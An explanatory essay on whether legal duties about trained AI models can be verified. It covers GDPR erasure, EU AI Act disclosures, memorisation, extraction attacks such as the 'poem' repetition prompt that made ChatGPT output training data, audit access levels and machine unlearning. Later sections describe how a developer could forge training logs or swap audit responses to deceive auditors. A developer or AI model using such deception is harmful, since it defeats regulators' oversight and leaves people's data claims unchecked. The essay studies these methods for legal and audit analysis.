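# Legal duties about what is inside an AI model, and why compliance cannot yet be verified

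## What the rules assume about a trained model, and what checking it would take

A generative AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers that a company produces by running a training program over enormous collections of text, images or other data. Legislators, courts and regulators now impose duties covering what the file may contain and what may go into making it. A company can easily declare that it has complied, but checking this is much harder, and for some duties there is no accepted method.

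The declarations fall into four kinds. A company may tell a woman who asked it to delete her personal data that it has erased the data from its model as well as from its databases. It may state that it did not train on articles that a newspaper had reserved against automated mining. It may assure a safety regulator that it has removed its model's knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Or it may publish a summary of its training data and vouch that the data came from the sources listed.

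Most of these examples are based on two European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data. Article 17, the "right to be forgotten", lets individuals demand that a company delete their data, with some exceptions. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep a copyright policy that respects rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also mitigate that risk.

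Computer scientists commonly read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as stored data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this reading is still open to debate. Under the AI Act, deleting dangerous knowledge is one way a developer might meet the duty to mitigate risk, but the Act doesn't require it. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) lists six places in the Act where altering a trained model might help a developer comply, but finds that for many of them the technique doesn't yet work well enough.

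### From corpus to weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of nodes that do simple arithmetic, joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights and a corpus that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program runs a stretch of tokens through the network, which outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the corpus, then slightly adjusts every weight that contributed to the error so that the correct token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this with the next stretch of tokens. After training on enough fairy tales, the network gives "time" a high probability after "once upon a".

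The program does not store each document in its own place. One document may shift every weight in the model, and one weight may carry traces of countless documents, as Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) explain in *The Files are in the Computer*. In a folder of photographs, by contrast, each picture has its own region of the disk and an index maps names to regions, so deleting one picture leaves the others intact. In their example of a model trained on Disney comics, there may be no "Scrooge McDuck" weight to find, and there is no list of the panels that the model can reproduce. Experiments broadly support this account. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that memorisation is "hard to pinpoint (and likely highly distributed)", although the same experiments did tie recitation to particular directions in some early and late layers.

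Copies can still survive in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorised an item when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that item. Their usual example is a photograph of a woman named Ann Graham Lotz. Researchers got the image model Stable Diffusion to reproduce it, slightly grainier than the original, by typing only her name.

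Most of a large training corpus leaves no such definite trace in the model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the largest model in their experiments, with 1.5 billion weights, could memorise less than 700 megabytes, while commercial corpora run to many terabytes. Their models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to generalise, and their memorisation of individual items declined. So a developer may have trained a model on a novel even if nobody can recover a sentence of it from the model.

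### The vocabulary of checking

Extraction means getting a model to output an item from its corpus. A common procedure gives the model the first fifty tokens of a document and checks whether it outputs the next fifty word for word. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in the corpus, even if the model cannot recite it. The result is a probability, and researchers dispute how reliable it is. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data, called the forget set. Retraining from scratch means building a new model without those data. It is the standard for judging unlearning, because data that a model was never trained on cannot have affected its weights.

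The yardstick has an exact form, which Marino and colleagues take from the mathematics of privacy. Let A be the training procedure, D the corpus, F the forget set and R everything else in D. The original model is M = A(D), and an unlearning procedure U turns it into U(M; F, R). Training involves chance, so both retraining and unlearning produce a spread of possible models. U qualifies as an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of possible models,

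Pr[U(M; F, R) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ B] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining are statistically indistinguishable, and researchers speak of exact unlearning. Anything looser is approximate.

The definition compares two distributions over models, but a regulator has only one model to examine. Estimating the distributions would require training the model many times, which nobody can afford at commercial scale, so researchers use proxies such as membership inference instead. A model may pass one proxy test and fail another, as Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of the field.

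### Three observers

How much someone can check about a model depends on their access to it. An ordinary user has black-box access, meaning she can type prompts and read the responses. Outside researchers often have only the same access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a developer's own staff may see the weights and the training pipeline.

Such a user can refute the developer's claims but can't confirm any of the four. If she extracts her home address after the developer has told her that it erased her data, and the system is not simply searching the web, the developer was wrong. A usable recipe for the toxic molecule would refute a claim that the knowledge is gone. A long passage from an opted-out article is strong evidence against a claim of non-use, and a passage from outside the declared sources is equally strong evidence against a published summary.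 She learns little even from a refusal, because a filter may be blocking an address that the weights still hold. As Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, black-box access gives no way to study a filter separately from the model behind it.

An auditor with white-box access can run the model's weights directly, without the filter. The auditor can also watch the activity inside the network and use an algorithm to search for the inputs most likely to draw out information the model still holds. Another option is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, which sometimes brings back abilities that seemed absent. White-box access is therefore the natural way to test a claim that dangerous knowledge is gone, and it also allows a more thorough test of erasure.

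An auditor with access to a model's internals can also be more confident that he is examining the right thing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the network's inner layers was decisive in catching the substitution. The classifiers were tiny, but any developer who answers an auditor's queries remotely could try the same thing. For estimating a classifier's bias between two groups, however, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the internals did.

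An auditor with white-box access can't check much better than a user whether the model was trained on the newspaper's articles or whether the published list of sources is accurate. The auditor may get better statistics for membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data, but the weights contain no list of the training sources.

For that, the auditor needs the training corpus itself. Casper and colleagues class this as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to code, documentation and the developer's internal findings. Unlike a model, a corpus can be searched like a database, so the auditor can look for the newspaper's web domain, compare the contents with the published summary, or check that a retrained model's corpus no longer includes the woman's data. The auditor still has to check whether this corpus, and no other, produced these weights. A training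 transcript, which records data order, settings and intermediate weights, in principle lets the auditor rerun parts of the training and compare the results. The corpus and these records help least with the claim about the toxic molecule, because a model might work out the method by combining items that each look harmless.

There is some direct evidence that access to both the weights and the training data matters. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective the organisers had hidden in a model. Teams with the weights and the training data found it, but the one team limited to black-box access did not.

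Current proposals for wider access come mainly from safety testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ties three levels of access to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and describes black-box access with minimal information as suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. That may be reasonable for a safety check, but it would be useless for checking a copyright opt-out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for non-public records, including decision logs and an accounting of computing power. The accounting could matter a good deal for provenance, because it might expose a training run that the developer left out of its documents.

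### Presence and absence

Extracting an item from a model once can prove that it is in the weights, but failing to extract it, however many times, does not prove that it is absent. This asymmetry affects all of the legal duties.

The economist Tyler Cowen has disputed that extraction proves anything. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, with examples of ChatGPT continuing its articles nearly word for word, Cowen replied that one could as well sue a toothpick company. Someone who measured a toothpick at exactly the right point, then converted the length into binary and then into English, could find the day's lead article there. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that all the information in the toothpick case comes from the person measuring, since the instructions for where to measure are effectively another way of writing out the article. When the *Times* gave ChatGPT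 an opening, it added hundreds of words that the prompt did not contain.

A model that repeats a text has not necessarily memorised it. ChatGPT can repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek* when the prompt contains it, but it repeats an invented version about spices and a diner equally well. An output is good evidence of memorisation when it is long, missing from the prompt and close to one distinctive document. A likeness is not enough, because an image generator can draw Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, a scene it cannot have copied from any film. Even a perfect extraction shows only that the text was in the corpus, not where the developer got it, which may have been a licensed archive or a website other than the complainant's.

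Failure to extract training data from a model is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it, because there are far too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 different prompts of fifty tokens. Most systems also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on another try. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, OpenAI had claimed that its training had taught ChatGPT to avoid memorisation. In late 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After a while it stopped and began to output training data, and a series of such prompts costing about $200 produced more than ten thousand items. The model had contained these copies all along, and nobody could explain why that request brought them out. Cooper and Grimmelmann know of no method that guarantees that a model has not memorised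 something it was trained on.

### The state of the weights and the process behind them

The only way to prove that a model has not memorised an article is to show that the article was never in its training corpus. This is evidence about how the weights were made, whereas prompting and probing examine the weights as they are now.

Claims about non-use of data and declared sources concern the training process, so they would remain true or false even if the developer destroyed the weights. A claim that dangerous knowledge has been removed concerns the state of the trained model, because regulators worry about whether it can help someone make a dangerous molecule, whatever its training data contained. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR could concern either process or state. Retraining without a person's data would satisfy a rule about process, but under a rule about state the developer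 complies only when nobody can get anything about that person out of the model.

A developer can satisfy one reading without satisfying the other. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the corpus and retrains. The new model might still draw him by generalising from the remaining data. Conversely, a developer can train a model not to output information from data that was used to train it.

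Some unlearning methods clearly show this dependence on process. One, known as SISA, splits the corpus into separate portions, trains a sub-model on each and combines the results. To honour a deletion request, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose portion contained the data. Xue and colleagues class this as exact unlearning, as good as retraining the whole model. But the guarantee holds only if the developer kept the portions separate and did the retraining, and an inspector with only the finished weights could not confirm either.

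### Why nobody can simply read the weights

All this would matter less if an inspector could open a model's file and see what was in it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, long aimed for something close to this. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set out to understand models fully by breaking them into comprehensible components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within six to eighteen months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were doing better, though the team did not yet trust them as a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar retreat from "ambitious reverse-engineering"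 a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The newer tools help laboratories catch a model misbehaving as it works. They are less useful to a data protection authority because they show what the network is computing in response to a particular input. An inspector who wants to know whether a document is anywhere in the weights still has to guess a prompt that would make the model retrieve it.

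*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. It argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most individual neurons, the nodes of the network, are understandable. Its best example is an older image network whose last layer had seemed impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to the network's size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the essay is right, inspectors may one day be able to check directly what information about chemistry a model contains. Interpretable neurons would still not show where that information came from. For example, a neuron that clearly responds to New York taxi licences would not reveal whether the model learned about them from the *Times*, a licensed archive or a taxi driver's blog.

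## Erasure requests under European and Californian privacy law

Suppose a woman in Lyon finds that a chatbot gives out her home address when someone types in her name. She has never had an account with the chatbot's developer, whose web crawler picked up the address from her cycling club's newsletter. She asks the developer to erase her data.

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles a person to have her data erased on any of six grounds. The *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body on which Europe's national privacy regulators sit, lists them. The company may no longer need the data, or may have processed it unlawfully. The person may have withdrawn her consent or successfully objected to the processing. Another law may require deletion, or the company may have collected the data from a child using an online service.

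The woman never consented to the use of her data, so she has no consent to withdraw. Developers who train on scraped web pages mostly rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but lets people object under Article 21. Her best grounds are therefore an objection or a claim that the developer had no right to use her data. Article 17 also has five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The exception for free expression would apply to a minister's request to remove his expenses scandal from a chatbot, but probably not to a private person's request to remove their address.

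The GDPR also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Article 5(2) makes a company responsible for complying with the regulation's basic principles, such as lawfulness and accuracy, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Article 24 extends this duty to the whole regulation. So after replying to the woman's request, the developer has to show that it handled the request properly, and she does not have to show that her address is still in the weights. The developer therefore has to prove that the address is absent, which no accepted test can yet do for a model's weights.

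The developer can find the newsletter in the stored corpus, delete it and keep a log. It is unclear whether Article 17 also applies to the model's weights. The article covers only personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and regulators disagree about whether weights contain personal data.

### The dispute over the weights

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the data protection authority in Hamburg, one of Germany's regional regulators, is the clearest denial that these models contain personal data. The name "Mia Müller" enters a model as fragments called tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then records that in some contexts "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would make *Mühe*, the German for "effort". Hamburg considers this a fact about language, not about anyone called Mia Müller. The EU's Court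 of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. Hamburg finds no such pointer in tokens or the relations between them.

A text file containing the woman's address is clearly personal data, even though its individual characters mean nothing on their own. This argument would wrongly imply that it isn't. The test should be whether someone can get the address back out.

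Hamburg has a better argument on that point. Under the Court's case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Extracting training data usually requires a deliberate attack that most users lack the skill to carry out. Confirming that the output is real training data, and not a chance match, requires access to the corpus. Bypassing a developer's safeguards may even be a crime in Germany. Hamburg gives little weight to the attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT for about $200, because that sum covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

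That is a fair reply to a laboratory attack, but the woman in Lyon only typed her name. The Hamburg data protection authority points out that a model can produce plausible personal details by coincidence. This is true of a common first name or a birthday, but hard to believe of an obscure person's street and house number.

Part of the disagreement is over whether model weights are like an encrypted file. Hamburg says they are not, because a key restores the whole text of an encrypted file and no key restores a whole training corpus. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes the middle view that a model contains only the small amount of personal data it memorised, usually because the data appeared often in the corpus, and that the prompt is the key to that data. Both can be right, because an erasure request is about one person, and a prompt may restore that person's address even though no prompt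 restores the corpus.

According to Hamburg's regulator, its Danish counterpart also holds that a model contains no personal data, and likens it to a statistical report. By contrast, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that all language models memorise some of their training data, so the GDPR still applies after training ends. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's position.

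If Hamburg is right, a company can keep a language model on its server without processing anyone's personal data. The woman can demand erasure of what users type and what the chatbot outputs, but she has no claim on the weights. It also does not matter to a company that deploys the model whether the developer trained it lawfully.

### The Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position, since national regulators had none. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, issued that December, gives national regulators a framework for judging individual models.

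The Board declined to give one answer for all models. Some clearly process personal data, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic her voice. Others have no such purpose, but personal data may still remain "absorbed" in their weights. The Board also holds that information, including information in a model's weights, can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, which undermines most of Hamburg's argument from tokens.

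A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data, "intentionally or not", by querying it. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They may ask for tougher testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can access.

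This is easier than proving that the data is absent, because a small enough risk is allowed. But the risk must be insignificant "for any data subject", and a commercial training corpus may mention hundreds of millions of people. A model fails if a stranger can get even one person's address by typing her name.

The Board wants regulators to look for extensive documentation. Ideally, they should find any data protection impact assessments, or the developer's reasons for not carrying one out, along with the advice of its data protection officer. They should also find a record of the measures the developer took to make people harder to identify, with the web addresses of its sources and the threats it considered. The developer should document how the model resists known attacks, including who tested it, when, how thoroughly and with what results. The Board also mentions the ratio of training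 data to weights, presumably because a model that is small relative to its training data has less room to memorise it. Finally, regulators should check what the developer told deployers and the public about the remaining risks.

None of this proves that a model is anonymous. The Board points out that withstanding well-known attacks does not show that a model would withstand others. Neither an unsupported claim of anonymity nor the declaration of conformity that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems is enough, although a regulator may take the declaration into account.

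If the regulator is not convinced by the documents that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the developer has breached Article 5(2), without first having to find anybody's data in the weights. It can then look at other breaches and impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase data. In some cases it may order the developer to erase the model itself.

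The accountability duty therefore lets a regulator act against a developer that cannot show its model is anonymous, without first proving that the model contains personal data. But the developer's failure does not establish whose data the model contains. The regulator could fine the company and still not know whether the woman's address is in the weights, or whether a later attempt to remove it had worked.

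The Board offers little help with that last step. It suggests that developers let people report memorised data along with the prompt that produces it, which the woman could easily do. The developer could then reproduce the problem and try unlearning techniques, though whether these can be shown to work is a separate question. The suggestion is sensible, but it appears in a list of optional measures that help a developer justify relying on legitimate interests, and the Board separates these from what the law already requires. Techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training appear in a similar list, under measures that go "beyond what is required by law". The Board thus accepts that weights may contain personal data but does not explain what Article 17 obliges a developer to do to them.

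### California's answer

California addressed the question by statute in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act. Under the new wording, which Francis, Do and Gray quote in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

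The word "exist" suggests storage, but the condition attached to AI systems is about output. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the abstract formats. The enacted text replaced this reference to weights with a condition about what the system can output.

This makes the law easier to apply in one respect. If a chatbot gives out a woman's address, it meets the condition, and nobody has to settle whether tokens can relate to a person. But a chatbot that searches the web can also output addresses that were never in its weights. If a filter blocks the address, the system might count as no longer "capable" of outputting it, or as capable but stopped by the filter. The answer may depend on whether the filter is part of the "system", a term the bill leaves undefined. The technology trade association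 CCIA (2024) objected to the missing definition when it pressed for a veto.

A Californian in the same position would have a more basic difficulty, because the state's right to delete covers personal information that a business has collected from the consumer herself. That describes the messages she typed to a chatbot much better than a newsletter that a crawler found.

### Deletion, exclusion and filtering

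A developer that grants a request like the one from Lyon typically deletes the newsletter from its stored data and leaves it out of future training runs. It also filters the chatbot's output so that the address no longer appears. None of this changes the weights of the model already in use.

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date. OpenAI said it could block information in response to prompts containing the person's name, but that this would block everything else about the person too.

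Filtering is arguably enough. The woman is harmed when strangers read her address, and a working filter prevents that. Retraining a large model for every request would be extremely expensive, and developers replace their models often, so leaving her data out of the next one should take effect fairly soon. In Hamburg's view, the law requires nothing more, because her right to erasure covers only inputs and outputs. Hamburg also recommends that companies add their own filters to the developer's.

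The European Commission has proposed writing something similar into the GDPR for especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, developers would first try to avoid collecting such data, and would erase any they collected anyway. Where erasure would take disproportionate effort, they would have to protect the data and keep them out of the model's outputs. If lawmakers accept this for sensitive data, it will be hard to insist on stricter treatment of less sensitive data, such as street addresses.

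The objection to filtering outputs is that the address remains in the model. The Board notes that measures aimed at outputs may not stop someone with direct access to a model from extracting data, and it wants regulators to consider such access, including through an unintended disclosure of the model. The objection is decisive for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can run it without the developer's filter. It is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, though the weights can still leak, and a filter that recognises the address in its usual form may miss a paraphrase or directions from the nearest metro station. Filtering also requires the company to keep a list of what it has erased, which seems at odds with erasure.

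Filtering does have the practical advantage that anyone, including a regulator, can test it by typing the woman's name and seeing whether the address comes up. Another prompt might still produce the address, but a regulator can do even less to confirm that the address has left the weights. If the Board is right about the law, developers have good reason to offer filtering, which they can demonstrate, instead of the removal that Article 17 may require.

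### What regulators have done so far

If the developer's reply does not satisfy her, the woman can complain to the French regulator. That regulator may have to work through its counterpart in another country, because under the GDPR the authority where the company has its main European establishment generally leads cross-border cases.

noyb brought a second complaint against OpenAI in March 2025, this time in Norway. A man had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his children, mixed with correct details such as his home town. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to adjust the model so that it would stop producing such results. Both complaints relied on the GDPR's principle of accuracy, and they show a limit of deletion at the source. No newspaper had reported the murders, so OpenAI had no document to delete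 and nothing to leave out of the next training run. Hamburg would allow the man to demand correction or erasure of the output, but holds that the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself.

The Italian regulator, the Garante, went further against OpenAI than any other regulator. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the alleged breaches, which included failures to report a data breach, to explain properly how the company used data, and to verify users' ages. Another alleged breach, based partly on Article 5(2), was that OpenAI had not proved that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data. Under the accountability duty in that article, the Garante did not have to prove that no legal basis existed. The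 judgment lists no alleged breach of Article 17.

The Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* reports that OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal, but the court considered only the first and held that this made it unnecessary to decide the others. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) describes the ruling as based almost entirely on a point of procedure, with consequences for how national authorities handle cross-border AI cases. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, or how much a developer must do to prove that it had one.

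The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted the Italian decision as the only final GDPR action of its kind in Europe and summarized the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". By that count, neither of noyb's complaints had led to a final decision by March 2026.

European regulators do enforce Article 17 in other settings. The Board's public register holds more than 500 final decisions on erasure in cross-border cases, more than on any other topic. In 2025 the Board also coordinated an action on erasure, in which 32 authorities sent organisations a common questionnaire and 764 organisations replied. Nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 began by gathering facts.

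The authorities rated overall compliance as "average" and found seven recurring problems. Many organisations had no proper procedure for handling requests, trained their staff poorly or told people too little about their rights. Some misused the exceptions or did not know how long they should keep data. Others had trouble deleting data from back-ups, or used weak anonymisation instead of deletion. None of these problems is specific to AI models, but the last two resemble the problem of erasing data from a model's weights. Some organisations struggle to erase a person's data even from back-ups, which are files that someone can search, and regulators learn of this largely by asking them. Article 17 is therefore still some way from producing reliable answers about neural networks, which cannot be searched in the same way.

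### The Digital Omnibus

The EU nearly changed its definition of personal data, on which the dispute depends. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under one amendment, data would not necessarily have been personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. Developers might well have used this to argue that weights are not personal data in their hands.

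White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents the member states, opposed the change and kept the existing definition in the negotiating position it announced in October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and talks on a final text cannot start until it does. For now, the definition that Hamburg and the Board interpreted still applies.

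Other parts of the package could still affect erasure. The Presidency of the Council of the EU suggested narrowing the Commission's exception for sensitive data to incidental and residual data in AI training. The Council also backed a clause on the legal basis for using personal data in AI. White describes it as a clarification that keeps appropriate safeguards. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, with no safeguards beyond those that already apply. If noyb is right, the woman in Lyon could no longer easily argue that the developer had used her address unlawfully, and she would have to rely on her right to object.

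## Testing whether a model has forgotten

Suppose that Article 17 does cover a model's weights, and that the developer in the Lyon case tells the woman it has removed her address from them. Computer scientists have a precise definition of successful removal, which compares the altered model with one that was never trained on the cycling club's newsletter, but they have no test that an outsider can rely on to check the developer's claim.

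### The definition, term by term

The (ε, δ) definition that Marino and colleagues set out compares unlearning with retraining without the forget set. For every set B of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in B must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ. The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped.

B can be any property a model might have, such as completing the woman's name with her street. Even a retrained model might do this by guessing a common street name. The factor e^ε limits how much more likely the property may be after unlearning than after retraining, and δ is a small extra allowance.

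Suppose 1% of retrained models would give the street, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, unlearning may produce such a model at most 1.2% of the time. If ε were 3, the limit would be about 20%, and the guarantee would give her little protection.

Because the inequality covers every property, it also rules out forgetting too much. Retrained models would probably treat the woman's name like any other unfamiliar name, so a procedure fails if it usually produces models that don't respond to it. That would also harm privacy, because a stranger could infer from the odd silence that there was something to forget, which researchers call the Streisand effect. The swapped inequality also requires unlearned models to do whatever retrained models usually do, about as often.

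Developers normally use unlearning to avoid the cost of retraining, so the retrained model in the definition doesn't exist. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of this kind "generally not auditable". It instead proposes testing the model's outputs for statistical independence, and proves that a model that passes this test and remains useful also meets an approximate version of the older definition.

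### Exact and approximate unlearning

SISA meets the definition exactly. It divides the corpus into shards, trains a sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the deleted data. If the newsletter is in one of twenty equal shards, honouring the woman's request takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining, because the other nineteen sub-models were not trained on it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares a trained network to a Lego castle built from friends' bricks. Ordinary training spreads each friend's bricks through the whole castle, while sharding keeps them in one wall.

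The developer has to choose sharding before training, so it can't help with an existing model. The saving also shrinks as requests affect more shards. Bogen and colleagues prefer "structural removal" to "exact unlearning", because people may take "exact" to mean that the model has perfectly forgotten a subject. Sharding removes only the influence of a particular document, so the model may still output the same address if a second cycling newsletter printed it.

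Approximate methods change the existing weights. One of them, amnesiac machine learning, records how much each item moved the weights during training and later subtracts that amount. Some of the item's influence remains, because all later training started from weights it had already shifted. Other methods come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers developed nearly all of these for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and the proofs don't directly apply to models that generate text.

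For language models, unlearning mostly means further training. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the correct next word less likely. The method has no built-in limit, and too much of it ruins the model. Later methods add normal training on the retained data, teach the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know", or scramble its internal activity when a subject it is meant to forget comes up. These methods take much less computation than retraining, but none comes with a proof that the model has forgotten, so the result has to be tested.

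### The forging argument

Thudi and colleagues argue that no inspection of the weights could settle the matter, however thorough. Their argument starts from how training uses data. The training program takes documents in batches. For each document it calculates how the weights would have to move to predict that document better, then it moves them by a small multiple of the average:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/b) · Σ g(w(t), x_i).

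Here b is the number of documents in the batch, g is the adjustment (the gradient) for document x_i, and η sets the step size. Only the average gradient changes the weights. Two batches with quite different contents may have nearly the same average, in which case they produce nearly the same weights.

Suppose the developer kept a full log of the training run, with the batch and the resulting weights at every step. For each batch that contained the newsletter, it finds a batch of other documents with almost the same average and logs that one instead. The log now describes a training run without the newsletter, though the model's weights haven't changed. An auditor who reruns the steps gets weights very close to the recorded ones, and he expects small differences anyway because graphics chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding.

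Training with the newsletter and training without it can therefore produce the same weights, so nobody can tell from the weights which run took place. Comparing distributions of models, as the formal definition does, doesn't solve this problem, because a forger who also controls how often each batch is used can match a whole distribution.

Such logs had seemed promising because they work against thieves. Someone who steals a finished model would have to invent its entire training history, and small errors would accumulate. But the developer already has the real log and needs to alter only a few entries.

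Forging gets easier with larger batches because their averages vary less. If σ² is the variance of the adjustments for single items, the probability that the average for a batch of b items lies further than r from the overall mean is at most σ²/(b·r²). This bound goes to zero as b grows, so nearly all large batches have about the same average, and one can replace another. Thudi and colleagues prove that a forger who can choose the batch size and collect fresh data indefinitely can find forgeable datasets for any tolerance above zero.

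They also tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Their program drew random batches that left out the chosen image and kept the batch whose training step came closest to the recorded one. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about one millionth. Even when the program could use only a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. Cryptographic proof of which computation took place would help, but it would not be enough, because a company could give a valid proof of a computation that used forged data. An audit would also need controls on where the data came from.

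### How hard forging is in practice

The auditor will compare an error of one millionth with ordinary rounding noise. Thudi and colleagues did not measure that noise, but Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) did in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, by recomputing the training steps of four small networks ten times. At standard precision on the same type of chip, the noise never exceeded about one millionth, and for the digit-reading network it was around a hundred-millionth. Forging an entire batch left errors at least ten thousand times larger than the noise, so an auditor who had measured the noise first would easily catch the forgery.

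Forging is harder to detect when the developer replaces one item in a large batch, which is closer to what an erasure request involves. With batches of 100 and the low-precision number format bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise and sometimes ten times larger. An item that the network had already learned well barely moved the weights, so the forger could easily find a substitute. At other points in training, forging a single item could leave an error nearly a hundred thousand times the noise.

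It isn't clear whether forging would be easier or harder with a commercial language model. Developers commonly train such models in bfloat16 with very large batches, which makes forging easier. They also train on many documents only once or a few times, so there are fewer steps to forge. But forging is hardest the first time a model trains on a document, when the document is least familiar to it. The largest network in these experiments had 5.7 million weights, far fewer than a commercial model.

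The auditor also has to decide how much error to accept. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures noise of a hundred-millionth on her own chip and sets her limit there. An honest developer who trained on a different chip could produce an error a hundred times larger and fail. They report that Baluta and colleagues would accept no error, arguing that computers are deterministic. That standard works if the auditor has the original hardware, software and random seeds, and existing attacks cannot meet it. Suliman and colleagues consider it unrealistic as a general rule.

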